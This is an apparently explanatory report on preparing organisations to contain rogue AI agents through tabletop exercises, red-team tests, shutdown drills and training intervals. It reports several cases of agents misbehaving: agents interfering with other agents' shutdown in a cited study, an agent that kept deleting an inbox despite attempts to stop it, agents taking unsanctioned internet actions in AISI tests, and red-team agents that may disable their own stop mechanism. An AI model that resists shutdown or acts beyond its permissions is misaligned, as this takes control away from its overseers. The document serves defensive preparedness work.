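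Suppose the engineer reads the alert, can't tell whether the address is allowed, and calls the commander at 02:16. She gets voicemail and tries twice more. At 02:22 she reaches the researcher, who says the agent is probably looking up documents and mentions the $100,000. She decides to keep watching. Everything she did was polite and reasonable, but by 02:25 she has missed two limits because she has neither paused the run nor found anyone with authority to decide.

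The second alert arrives at 02:30. The playbook requires the commander's approval to stop a training run, so she calls again, then gives the order herself at 02:41, six minutes late. The stop mechanism reports success, and she closes the alert. At 02:53 the security responder asks for the network log and finds the three agents. The cluster engineer knows how to cut them off, but 12 minutes have passed since the order, so the team has missed this limit too. They answer the outside company on time. When the researcher asks to restart, the lawyer and the security responder each say the other should approve it.

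In the review, the facilitator should first ask the engineer why she kept watching, and then what she should have done. If she says she didn't think she was allowed to spend $100,000, more training won't help much, and the company has to change the rule.

Under the after-action report, the on-call engineer could pause any run without approval, and nobody would blame her for a false alarm. The head of research would sign this rule, since the security team's word alone might not convince the engineer. The paging system would call a deputy if the commander didn't answer within three minutes. Whoever leads a run must list its permitted addresses before it starts. Whoever orders a stop must check the network log before closing the alert, and one named person would approve restarts. Each correction would have an owner and a date. A month later, someone who did not write the report would call two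 engineers at random and ask whether they may stop a run by themselves.

The exercise also raises the question of whether to stop for every such alert, which management should decide beforehand rather than leave to an engineer at night. If only one in twenty of these alerts is real, stopping for all of them costs 2 million dollars for each real incident, which management may or may not consider acceptable. Management could lower the cost by having the system save a copy of the model every 30 minutes, so that a two-hour stop would cost at most 50,000 dollars.

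### Talking about a stop and carrying one out

The main objection to tabletop exercises is that they test whether people know the written procedure, not whether they can carry it out. When an engineer says "I would use the stop mechanism", the facilitator has to take her word for it. She may have lost her permission in the last reorganisation, or the mechanism may not work on the new cluster. Participants also know that they are in an exercise, so they assume the alert is not a false alarm, and stopping an imaginary run has no consequences. A team that would hesitate over a real alert at night may therefore act decisively in the exercise.

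OpenAI's incident of 20 September partly supports this objection. The automatic stop failed, which a discussion could not have revealed. Staff were then confused about whether they should stop the run themselves, and this may account for much of the two and a quarter hours between the alert and the manual stop. A facilitator could have discovered the confusion weeks earlier by taking five minutes to ask whose job it is to stop a run when the automatic stop fails.

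Discussion is an easy way to find unclear decision rights, because the problem lies in what people believe about their own authority. Two people who each think the other must approve a restart will say so when asked separately. The invented exercise takes eight people two hours, or 16 hours of staff time plus preparation, and puts no system at risk. Tests that actually stop a system take more resources and care, so using one to discover that the commander has no deputy would be wasteful.

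But even a perfect discussion can shorten only part of the time to contain. In the invented company that took 40 minutes to detect an incident, 15 to decide and 5 to stop the agents, a tabletop exercise can shorten little except the 15 minutes spent deciding. Halving them would cut the total from 60 minutes to 52.5. A company with slow detection should fix its monitoring first. OpenAI had the opposite problem in September, when it detected the incident quickly but stopped it slowly. Nobody should report the times from a tabletop exercise as the time to contain, because the participants never had to log in to anything.

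A facilitator can reduce the false decisiveness that exercises produce. The engineer should write down her decision before anyone else speaks, because she won't have seven colleagues around her during a real incident at night. The researcher should argue in earnest for continuing, using the real cost and deadline. In some exercises the first alert should be harmless, with evidence of that available to anyone who looks. Otherwise, engineers will learn only that alerts in exercises are always real.

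Many exercises probably fall short of this. Brian Donohue, a researcher at Daylight Security, complains in Hurley's article that most people hold them because they heard it was a good idea, and end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" with no measurable result. Hurley also cites advice from CYGNVS, which sells an incident-response platform, to set success criteria beforehand and add obstacles such as failed tools. Both views rest on the practical experience of people who sell exercises and related products, rather than on measurements of whether the exercises work.

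CISA's and RAND's accounts of their exercises record what participants said they had learned or needed, but not how they performed in a later incident, so they don't show whether the exercises improved the response. OpenAI's participation in 2024 isn't evidence for or against a benefit, because that exercise covered a different kind of incident and nobody knows how OpenAI's staff would have performed without it.

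A large company could measure the effect of a tabletop exercise on its own teams. If it had twelve on-call teams, it could choose six at random for the exercise, then time all twelve a month later in the same unannounced live drill. If the times within each group typically vary by about 10 minutes around the average, a difference of less than about 13 minutes between the two averages could easily be chance, so a test with twelve teams would detect only a large effect. Several companies could pool their results to find a smaller one, provided that they used the same scenario and started the clock at the same point. They should also count needless stops, since a team could improve its time by stopping everything.

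### When to repeat the exercise

Hurley notes that the security standard for payment cards and US health-privacy rules require organisations to test their incident-response plans regularly. For AI agents, the interval is a matter of judgement for now, and every six months seems reasonable for the full exercise. If AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks holds, in six months agents will be able to handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as they can now. A scenario written a year ago might have agents taking hours over something they now do in minutes.

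A full exercise tests only one on-call engineer, so a company with twelve engineers on the rota and two exercises a year would need six years to test them all. The company should repeat the first half hour of the scenario with every engineer each year. Each session needs only the engineer, a facilitator and someone to play the engineer's colleagues on the telephone, so twelve sessions would take 18 hours of staff time, about as much as one full exercise. The facilitator should make the alert a false alarm in some sessions, because engineers will tell each other about the scenario.

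Some changes are too important to wait for the next date:

| Event | Extra exercise |
|---|---|
| An agent gains internet access or permission to change data | The first half hour, with the new permission in the scenario, before the change takes effect |
| A new incident commander or deputy starts | The unanswered call and the request to restart |
| The company hires an outside partner to test its models | A joint exercise with the night staff of both companies, before the first test |
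| The company has a near-miss, or another company discloses an incident | The first alert from that case, with the details changed, within a week |

An extra exercise after another organization's incident can be very short. On 17 July 2026, the morning after Hugging Face announced its break-in, any company running large numbers of agents could have gathered its responders and asked how they would find out whether the agent responsible was theirs. At OpenAI, this would have been two days before the alert that led it to stop the runs.

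## Live tests: red teams against defenders and shutdown drills for agents

A tabletop exercise records what people believe they would do. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software, in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could root out rogue agents, but only 26 per cent thought they could measure the impact within minutes. A live test shows how long it takes to contain an incident. In one kind, a red team attacks the organisation without telling the people on duty. In another, the organisation orders its own agents to stop and checks whether they do.

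### One attack, two security teams

On 25 August 2026 CISA published *A Tale of Two SOCs*, an advisory about two red-team tests it had run at the same time. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that reads security alerts and acts on them. CISA tested a provider of government services and a water utility, both at their own request, and did not name either.

Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that the red team got into several workstations at both a water utility and a government organisation. The utility's staff isolated the three affected workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At the government organisation, the red team reached the business systems it was after and nobody responded. It then read the security staff's email and saw that alerts about its activity were arriving but nobody was acting on them.

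The utility's quick response ended the secret part of its test early. To test the later defences, CISA had insiders give the red team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed, a method called "assume breach". The team then took control of the network and reached every employee's cloud email. Staff stopped an attempt to get near the industrial control systems, but they caught only part of this later activity (Bennet, 2026, *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*). A real intruder who got past the utility's first alerts might therefore have got far into its systems.

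The government organisation did receive low- and medium-severity alerts, but thousands of false alarms, many rated higher, buried them. The utility's first alerts were also only of medium severity, according to Compliance Hub (2026), but its staff could see them. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, describes one real alert that the government organisation's staff examined but closed as a false alarm because they couldn't work out who owned the system or what it was for. The organisation's several security centres used different tools and couldn't see each other's alerts. It also had no written escalation procedure, and staff who were unsure tended to wait.

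WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), written for the water industry, attributes the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting defenders act fast, rather than to a bigger budget. A security strategist quoted in IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* goes further, saying the gap had nothing to do with tools or maturity. That claim is hard to reconcile with the incompatible tools used by the government organisation's security centres. Two cases can't show which difference mattered most, and the tests weren't identical, since the red team's first emails at the government organisation came from an internal address. But CISA (2024) had already found that bureaucracy and decentralised teams hindered defenders in a 2023 test of a federal agency, which makes it more convincing that letting defenders act fast helped the utility.

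Unclear ownership is probably the easiest of these failures to repeat with AI agents, because a team can start a new agent in an afternoon without registering it. A company can check for this by picking a running agent at random each month and timing how long the person on call takes to reach its owner.

The utility's times also may not be a suitable target for agents. They measure how long staff took to isolate a workstation, and many agents work entirely through cloud services and have no workstation to isolate. Starks reports that neither organisation had a procedure for revoking compromised access tokens, so an intruder already working in the cloud could have continued after losing the workstation.

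Passing a live test also depends on what counts as success. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, Kathy Hsu of the security-testing company AttackIQ points out that one team may count an alert as a success while another expects containment. The government organisation would have passed if an alert had been enough.

CISA's tests may also become harder to get. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI summarised a September 2026 report on reduced access to hands-on federal assessments. Critics feared that smaller operators could not find affordable replacements.

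### What can keep running after a stop

Operators of agents also need to test their own stop mechanism. In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a "stand-down drill" for this. While its agents are working together, the organisation orders them to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and have stopped all activity.

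A stop order sent only as a message to the model fails if the model doesn't obey it. A drill should therefore test whether the agent has lost access to its tools, regardless of how it replies.

Agents may also interfere with each other's shutdown, which testing them one at a time would miss. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports a September 2026 study by Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff that covered 17 models. An agent interfered with another's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs. These were controlled experiments, so the percentages don't predict what agents would do in a company's own systems.

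Even if an agent obeys a shutdown command, stopping it may not cancel actions it has already started, such as a payment instruction sent to another system, as Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* explains. The article also cites NCSC guidance from August that emergency controls may have to cut network access and the links between agents and the servers running their models, as well as stop the agents' own processes.

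A real failure shows why shutdown drills should account for where the person giving the order is. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, has described an agent that began deleting her entire email inbox and continued despite many attempts to stop it. She had to run to her desktop computer to shut it down, according to a retelling of her account by the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The account doesn't establish why the earlier attempts failed. But an engineer on call may be an hour from the office, so the drill should start with only the phone and laptop the engineer would have at home.

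People may also lack the authority to use a mechanism that works. Oren Perez's paper *The Law of Stop* analysed 1,213 AI incidents and found no usable stop in roughly 80 per cent, according to Financial Express. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal rather than technical. The 80 per cent probably overstates how often stops are missing, because an incident that somebody stops at once is less likely to be recorded. Still, a drill in which the organisers press the stop button themselves would miss the legal gaps, which were the more common problem in Perez's cases.

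### A stand-down drill, step by step

Suppose a broadband provider has 20 agents that update customer accounts, and one of them divides the work among the others. Before the drill, staff list what each agent can reach, which credentials it holds, where its instructions are queued, and which other programs it can hand work to. For retiring agents, IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* recommends reviewing the last 60 days of activity to see whether an agent's work matches expectations, and giving each agent its own key. Both steps are just as useful before a drill. If agents share a key, staff can't revoke one agent's access without cutting off the others.

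The agents work on invented customers in a copy of the production system. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, suggests including a pending supplier notification and a queued account update, then withdrawing permission halfway through the task. The organisers also have one agent pass some of its updates to a separate program.

At 14:00 the drill's organisers have an agent contact a forbidden address that the company controls. The engineer on call knows that drills happen but not when. She acknowledges the alert at 14:07 and orders all the agents stopped at 14:11. At 14:12 the dashboard shows all 20 as stopped.

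Now someone other than the engineer checks the result without using the dashboard. The checker tries every old credential, looks for running processes, and reads the network log and the queues. He also restarts a server to see whether a scheduler brings the agents back, and waits until the last scheduled action is due. He finds that the separate program updated 13 accounts before its credential expired at 14:30. At 14:42 the mail service sent the scheduled supplier notification.

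| Measure | How the checker takes it | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the forbidden contact until the engineer acknowledges the alert | 10 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Time to decide | From then until the order to stop | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Time to stop | From the order until the last action by an agent or anything it started | 5 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Activity left over | Actions after the order | None | 14 |
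| Work lost | Agent time to repeat, and accounts left half-changed | 10 hours, no accounts | 5 hours, 6 accounts |

Containment took 42 minutes, but the dashboard would have shown 12. The engineer met both of her limits, so retraining her would not help. The company has to make the stop mechanism clear the queues and revoke every credential an agent has passed on.

The six half-changed accounts need a different fix. It would be safer to stop the agents at once, then have a separate program reverse any unfinished changes, than to let each agent finish its current change, because a hijacked agent could use the extra time to do more damage. In the next drill, staff can check whether the program restores the accounts correctly.

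After the repairs, the company should run the same drill again because, as Hsu notes, closing a repair ticket shows only that somebody did the work, not that the defence improved. If the second drill goes well, staff can stop a few agents in production at a quiet hour, since the test copy may use different credentials or lack a connection that production has. If the agents run inside a supplier's software, the supplier should take part. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the supplier or the customer's chief information officer may order such a stop, and a drill is a good time to settle it.

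The company should also leave the agents off for an hour while people do the essential work. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes this for defence programmes, along with a requirement that a stop take effect within the time the mission allows. For the broadband provider, the hour would show whether staff can still handle urgent faults. If they can't, managers will be reluctant to approve a stop and will probably take longer to decide in the next drill.

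### How much twelve successful drills prove

Suppose the company then passes twelve monthly drills in a row. This sounds like strong evidence, but a mechanism that often fails could produce the same record by luck. If the true chance of failure in each drill is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

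p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a response passes twelve drills in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 22 per cent. A response that failed 22 per cent of the time would still pass all twelve about 5 per cent of the time.

| Drills in a row without a failure | Time needed at one a month | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 months | 53% |
| 12 | 1 year | 22% |
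| 24 | 2 years | 12% |
| 59 | Nearly 5 years | Just under 5% |

One failure among the twelve would raise the upper limit from 22 to about 34 per cent. The company would then need 93 drills instead of 59 to show a failure rate below 5 per cent, assuming no further failures.

The calculation assumes that the system stays the same for five years, which no company running agents can promise. If the provider installs a new model after the eighth drill, only four drills have tested the current system, and the plausible failure rate based on those four is 53 per cent. The first eight still provide some evidence if the change was small. A new model might leave the mechanism that revokes credentials untouched, for example, but it might also pass work to other programs more often. The company should therefore record which model, tools and permissions each drill covered and repeat the drill after any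 of them change.

It also assumes that the drills are independent, so that a hidden fault has a new chance to appear in each one. Twelve drills on Tuesday afternoons with the same engineer test nearly the same conditions each time. They would never reveal that her colleague lacks permission to revoke credentials, or that a scheduler restarts agents at midnight. Running 59 automated trials in one afternoon would satisfy the formula but have the same weakness.

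The company can collect evidence faster by testing the stop mechanism separately. Every night, at a random hour, a program could start a few harmless agents, stop them and check that nothing remains. The tests would need no staff unless one failed, and 59 successful tests would take about two months. They don't measure whether an engineer would notice an alert or dare to order a stop, so the company still needs the monthly drills. A response succeeds only if detection, decision and stopping all work. If each failed independently 5 per cent of the time, about 14 per cent of responses would fail.

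Recording only pass or fail also discards useful information. If the limit is five minutes and the time to stop an agent rises from one minute to four over six drills, the company has passed every drill but has a problem. Cyrille Badeau of the security company Securonix similarly writes in *The perfect SOC* that regular exercises let teams see where their response has slowed.

### AI red teams that attack continuously

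A nightly stop test checks only for failures its designers thought of. An AI red team can look for others after every change. This matters because, as Hsu writes, a new cloud service, a changed permission or an adjusted detection rule can undo a defence that passed its last test. OpenAI found remaining weaknesses in its rebuilt training environment this way in the autumn, and it plans to run such attacks continuously.

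A company could give its red-team agents four hours in a copy of the system after each change to a model, tool or permission. Their goal might be to reach a marked file outside their limits, or to keep a process running after a stop command. When they succeed, engineers fix the weakness and add the method to a list that the agents repeat after each later change, so that old weaknesses don't return unnoticed. The agents should also spend part of the four hours trying new ideas, so that their attacks don't become as predictable as the nightly test.

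A company that uses agents as its red team is instructing them to get past controls, and they may also act outside the test. In the AISI tests of July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review. At that rate, a company that did one run every night would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one unsanctioned action within a month. The rate for a company's own tests could be far lower, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. But a red team needs a capable attacker, so companies will be tempted to switch off the same safeguards.

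The US agencies' guidance of October 2026 would allow AI red teams only where actions outside the test could not harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, recommends regular red-teaming for agents used in cyber defence, along with human approval for high-impact actions and strict isolation, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. In practice, this means running AI red teams in a closed copy of the production environment, with no working production credentials and no route to the internet. The stop mechanism for the red-team agents should sit outside the copy, because they may well disable the one they are attacking inside it. Human testers can then try the most important findings in production,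 since they can pause and ask before a risky step.

Continuous attacks also produce a steady stream of alerts. If the security team knows that they come from a test, it learns to ignore them and may miss a real escape, which can look the same, but a team that doesn't know may spend hours investigating the company's own agents. CISA's tests relied on a few insiders who knew about the attack, and a company could do the same. Most red-team runs would send their alerts to a separate queue that software checks. Perhaps once a month, without warning, one run's alerts would go to the person on call, and an insider would tell her it was a test only after she had decided what to do.

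### Stopping automatically or waiting for a person

In the drill, the engineer needed 11 minutes to notice the alert and give the order. Some suppliers already sell software that could have done both in seconds. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a product from Trust3 AI that can stop an agent automatically when the agent's security score falls below a set threshold. CrowdStrike's tool acts only when an authorised administrator triggers it.

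Both depend on recognising the right agent. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga compares CrowdStrike's tool to a brake and says a brake doesn't help anyone decide when to press it. At the government organisation in CISA's test, software that isolated a machine after every alert would have interrupted normal business thousands of times, while software that acted only on high-severity alerts would have missed the red team entirely. An organisation with alerts like these has to fix them before letting software act on them.

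With better alerts, the choice depends on what a false alarm costs. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, H the extra damage from waiting for a person in a real incident, and C the cost of a needless stop. An automatic stop is worth it on average when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, that is, when

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose that waiting adds 200,000 dollars of damage. If a needless stop costs 5,000 dollars, automatic stops are worthwhile even when only one alert in 40 is real. If it costs 100,000 dollars, like the interrupted training run in the tabletop exercise, at least one alert in three has to be real. A company may therefore want automatic stops for its customer-service agents and a human decision for its largest training runs. The 200,000-dollar figure is a guess, and the damage could be far higher for an agent that can attack other companies.

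Lowering C is often easier than improving the alerts. In SC Media's *Stay ahead in the SOC*, Dan Brostron of Palo Alto Networks argues against isolating a machine immediately, because this is very disruptive when the alarm is false. He prefers software that reduces privileges or asks for extra proof of identity while an analyst investigates. For an agent, the software could block outside connections and deletions for 15 minutes and leave everything else running. If that costs 500 dollars and prevents the same damage, it is worth doing even when only one alert in 400 is real. These limits prevent less damage if the agent can do harm inside the company.

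Suppliers also offer tools that can stop only one agent. JetStream Security says its tool shuts down a compromised agent while everything else keeps running, and that staff can reverse the stop (Help Net Security, *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, 2026). This makes false alarms less disruptive and suits a support agent that works alone. If an agent can exchange messages with others, as OpenAI's could in July, the automatic stop should cover the whole group until somebody has read the messages.

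The security company Check Point would choose the response by cause, according to ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*. It says software must stop a hijacked agent at once, because no person can react in time. Check Point considers it far more common for an agent to pursue its own task too persistently, and would steer such an agent towards a safe alternative. In its experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking the dangerous action, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without any protection. These are a supplier's results from a research setting. It is also hard to tell a hijacked agent from an overly persistent one in the first minutes of an incident.

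Check Point is more convincing about the harm of stopping agents too readily. A stop can leave a software migration or a customer's request half finished, and users who repeatedly lose work will look for ways around the automatic stop. The company should count needless stops and ask the agents' owners whether they have moved any work to unmonitored agents. If they have, the automatic stop covers less than its record suggests.

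Automatic stopping also leaves staff with less practice at stopping agents by hand, which they have to do when it fails, as it did at OpenAI on 20 September. In some drills, the organisers should therefore disable the automatic stop without telling staff, and time how long they take to notice and stop the agents.

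## Keeping people ready: evidence from resuscitation training and nuclear plant drills

Nobody appears to have published a long-term study of how quickly AI incident responders lose their skills. The nearest research concerns people who check the work of automated systems, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that long-run changes in their ability to detect errors have yet to be measured. Hospitals and nuclear plants have better evidence, because they too depend on people who rarely use a skill but must get it right when they do.

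### How quickly an unused skill fades

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 results from studies in which a total of 8,719 people learned a task, went without practice and then took a test. The paper gives each loss of skill in standard deviations, which measure how widely trainees' scores spread around the average. If the loss is one standard deviation, about 84 per cent of people fresh from training would beat the average person who has gone without practice since training.

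| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | About 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

The article's abstract gives a loss of 1.4 after more than a year, and its detailed results give 1.27. Both figures rest on three results. Arthur and colleagues conclude that loss grows with time and report a correlation of −0.51 across the eight groups. Without the first row, however, the correlation shrinks to about −0.07. People clearly lost a good deal within days or weeks, but these data can't show how much more they lost later, because each row covers different tasks and people. Most of the results also came from laboratories.

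A newer and much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combines 1,344 results from 457 reports and treats time as a continuous quantity. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. Without practice, people lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months.

The newer review covers skills with a physical component, but stopping an agent is mostly mental work. Arthur and colleagues found a larger loss for mental tasks (1.15) than for physical ones (0.75), so a responder who never uses the skill may lose half of it in less than 6.5 months. But most responders use parts of it every week. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which pooled 111 results, found an average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship with time.

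Both large reviews found that accuracy declines more than speed. In the 1998 data, the loss was 1.00 for accuracy and 0.32 for speed. An engineer who last practised a year ago may therefore enter the commands quickly but miss one of the clusters, and a drill that measured only her time would count as a success.

It is less clear whether people forget fixed procedures faster than open-ended problem solving. Most earlier studies found that they do, and Arthur and colleagues expected the same, but in their data people retained fixed procedures better (a loss of 0.71, against 1.04 for open-ended problem solving). A company should therefore test both the shutdown steps and the judgement about which agents to stop.

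### Resuscitation: short sessions, repeated

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) combines chest compressions with breaths. It is easier to study than most emergency skills because a training manikin can measure the depth and speed of each compression.

In *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025) compared retraining every three months with retraining every six, using a simulator that gives feedback. The average overall score rose from 86 per cent at the start to 96 per cent with retraining every three months and 95 per cent with retraining every six. They found no difference between the intervals and concluded that retraining every six months may be enough.

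The results for compression depth, the skill on which people started worst, make that conclusion less certain. The score rose from 60 per cent to 83 per cent with training every three months and to 75 per cent with training every six months. The margins of error overlap, so the 8-point gap could be chance, or it could be a real benefit that the study was too small to confirm. An average can also hide a weakness in one step of a shutdown drill, for example if an engineer detects and decides quickly but always forgets to revoke the credentials.

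Reviews of CPR research support repeated training but don't establish how often people should retrain. The evidence is clearest against a single training day with no follow-up. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* found that people who trained in spaced sessions kept the skill better than people who trained once, although many studies followed participants only briefly and several had a moderate to high risk of bias. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies* concludes that the best retraining interval for the resuscitation of children is still unknown.

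For AI responders, practice every three months seems a reasonable starting point. At the rate of decline in the 2025 review, accuracy would fall by about a quarter of a standard deviation between sessions, compared with almost a full standard deviation over a year. In a 15-minute session, an engineer could stop a harmless agent, revoke its credentials and check the network log. The practice system would immediately show her anything she had left running, much as the manikin does for a shallow compression. For twelve engineers, these sessions would take a total of 12 hours a year. They would still need the yearly telephone exercise, which tests whether they know they are allowed to stop a run.

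A large company could look for a better practice interval by adapting the trial in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2020). The trial randomly assigned 475 nursing students at 10 schools to practise CPR daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly. Each school had students in all four groups, so differences between schools could not distort the comparison. Every student had four sessions, so the daily group finished in four days while the quarterly group needed nine months. That design suits a study of how to teach a skill, so a company that wanted to learn how to maintain one would instead have some engineers practise monthly and others quarterly for a full year, then test everyone in the same week without warning.

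### How US nuclear plants keep emergency teams current

Most members of a nuclear plant's emergency team have other jobs and take up their emergency posts only when something goes wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a full exercise every two years and sends inspectors to watch it. Plants also run smaller drills between these exercises. In one NRC example, a plant holds seven full-scale drills in two years.

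The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), in effect since January 2025, sets out two measures of the team. Both cover the previous eight quarters and include real emergencies.

| Indicator | What the plant counts | Oversight may increase below | NRC takes specific action below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill and exercise performance | Share of key decisions that were both timely and correct | 90% | 70% |
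| Drill participation | Share of key team members who have taken part | 80% | 60% |

The key decisions are how serious the emergency is, what to tell the authorities, and what to recommend to protect the public. An AI company might similarly have to decide how severe an alert is, whether to stop the run, and whom to notify.

The NRC introduced the participation indicator because a plant could otherwise reach 90 per cent on the performance indicator by using the same small group every year and coaching it through several rehearsals first. People can attend a drill without deciding anything, so a drill counts towards participation only if its decisions also count towards performance. The NRC also considered counting completed training but rejected the idea, because people who complete a course may still perform badly.

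The thresholds rest on weaker evidence. To set the 90 per cent threshold, NRC staff inferred from inspection reports that teams had got 1,359 of 1,410 decisions right, or 96 per cent. They then subtracted a standard deviation, calculated by a method they admit is not rigorous, and rounded up. They had no data for the 80 per cent threshold. Experts from the agency and the industry agreed on it, and some inspectors found it too generous. The performance indicator did broadly identify plants whose emergency preparedness was getting worse. An AI company has good reason to copy the two indicators together, but less reason to copy their thresholds.

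The formula also encourages practice, because a bad drill lowers the percentage less if a plant has held many others. The NRC regards this as an advantage. At an AI company it could be a problem, since a few thousand successful automatic stop tests would keep the percentage high even if people made many bad decisions. The company should count only drills in which a person had to make a decision.

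Plants also cannot keep rehearsing the same scenario. The NRC sets requirements for exercises over an eight-year cycle, and some exercises simulate an attack on the plant. Under the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), the procedure its inspectors have followed since July, the agency may ask for another exercise if a plant reuses much of a scenario that the same people have recently practised. Inspectors also watch for organisers who give participants hints, because a hint can hide a weakness. One success by a well-drilled team does not necessarily prove the plant has corrected an earlier problem. If an outdated telephone list delays a warning to the authorities, inspectors treat this as a failure to comply with the rules.

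The inspectors don't reveal the weaknesses they have seen until the plant has finished its own review, which tests whether the plant can find its own mistakes. An AI company could easily do the same after a shutdown drill. If an observer privately lists eight problems and the team's after-action report contains only five of them, the company learns that its reports probably miss other problems too.

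On 25 March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with others, cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that inspectors will now examine every two years, instead of every year, how plants evaluate their drills. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that, under a separate change, plants will lead mock attacks on their own sites by 2028, with the NRC observing.

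The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) justifies these changes with 25 years of records, including a fall of about 60 per cent in the yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident. No AI company has a comparable record to support citing the changes as a precedent for lighter checks. The fall also reflects how well the reactors run more than how well the emergency teams would respond. The agency decided against replacing all its indicators at once but planned to review them one by one from January 2026, so the thresholds may change.

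### What turnover does to an exercise programme

Research on forgetting covers people who once had the skill. A newcomer never had it. Suppose a company replaces 30 per cent of its responders each year, evenly over the year, and everyone on the team takes part in every exercise. After t years without an exercise, the share of the team that has never practised is:

share never practised = 1 − 0.7^t

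With an annual exercise, t reaches 1 just before the next one, and the share is 30 per cent. With quarterly exercises, t reaches ¼ and the share is about 8.5 per cent. An incident can happen on any day, so the average share between exercises also matters. Responding may also require three people, such as an engineer, a commander and someone who can isolate the cluster, all of whom should have practised.

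| Time between exercises | Never practised, evening before the next exercise | Never practised, average day | Chance that three people have all practised, evening before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30% | 16% | 34% |
| 6 months | 16% | 8% | 59% |
| 3 months | 8.5% | 4% | 77% |
| 1 month | 3% | 1.5% | 91% |

By the NRC's participation measure, the company with annual exercises would fall to 70 per cent, below the 80 per cent threshold, while the company with quarterly exercises would stay above 91 per cent. The 30 per cent is an assumption, which each company should replace with its own figure.

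Few companies could bring the whole team to every exercise. If a company holds four exercises a year but a different quarter of the team attends each, each person practises once a year. The share of the team that has never practised is then about 20 per cent just before an exercise, more than twice the 8.5 per cent in the table. The company's records would show four exercises a year whether the whole team attended each one or only a quarter did.

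Unannounced drills spread practice even less evenly. If a company holds one a month and tests whichever of its twelve engineers happens to be on call, each engineer has about a 35 per cent chance of going a year without a drill. The company could pass all twelve drills while four of its engineers took part in none.

A company should therefore track practice for each person. A date alone is not enough, because it doesn't show what the person did or on which system. This invented record is from 1 December, after the company moved its agents to a new platform in August:

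| Person | Last practice | What the person did | Ready for a shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 12 November | Stopped the agents on the new platform | Yes |
| Second engineer | 3 June | Stopped the agents on the old platform | After practising on the new one |
| Third engineer, hired in September | None | Nothing yet | Only alongside a colleague |
| Commander | 12 November | Attended while the deputy decided | After leading a drill |
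| Deputy commander | 12 November | Decided to stop the run | Yes |

Four of the five (80 per cent) have taken part in a drill within the year, which would just meet the NRC's threshold, but only two have practised their own task on the system they would have to stop. The same record would also show which of the product engineers Anthropic lent to security could still help in a large incident.

### Newcomers, deputies and the next shift

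The simplest way to handle turnover is to require everyone to practise before taking a shift alone. Then no untested person is on call alone, even if the company holds only one full exercise a year. The drawback is that fewer people can cover shifts for the first few weeks after each hire, and a manager who is short of staff will be tempted to make an exception. The software that assigns shifts could enforce the rule by blocking anyone without a current practice record.

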